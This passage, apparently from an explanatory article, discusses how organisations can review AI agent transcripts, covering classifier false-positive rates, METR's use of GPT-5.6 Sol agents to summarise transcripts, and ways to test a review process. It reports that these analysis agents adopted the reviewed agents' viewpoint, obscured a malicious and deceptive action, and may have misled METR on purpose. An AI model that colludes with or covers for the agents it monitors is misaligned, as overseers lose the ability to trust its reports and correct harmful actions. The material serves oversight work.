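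A program that flags 90% of the serious messages and 1% of the others would find 18 of the 20 serious ones, but it would also flag about 700 harmless ones. Only one flag in 40 would be correct. Flagging also depends on categories that someone has to define and a model has to tell apart. METR's classifier confused two related kinds of activity so often that the investigators combined them.

Summaries take less time to read but can mislead. METR had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, and these agents produced over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One summary didn't make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran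 on the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had misled it on purpose. METR thinks a careful person would have avoided most of their errors, but not in the time available.

An organisation can combine these methods so that each covers some of the others' gaps. Ordinary software can flag exact violations, such as a connection to a server outside the EU. A person can read a random sample of the unflagged messages to see what kinds of problem the software misses. Every summary should cite message numbers so readers can open the originals.

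Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the review process. An owner can pick finished tasks and ask reviewers to work out what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened, then measure how long they take and how often they are right. The retailer could give its records to an employee who had no part in the move and ask how the customer's address reached Virginia. If the employee blames the loyalty subagent, the records don't show clearly enough that the orchestrator left out the rule.
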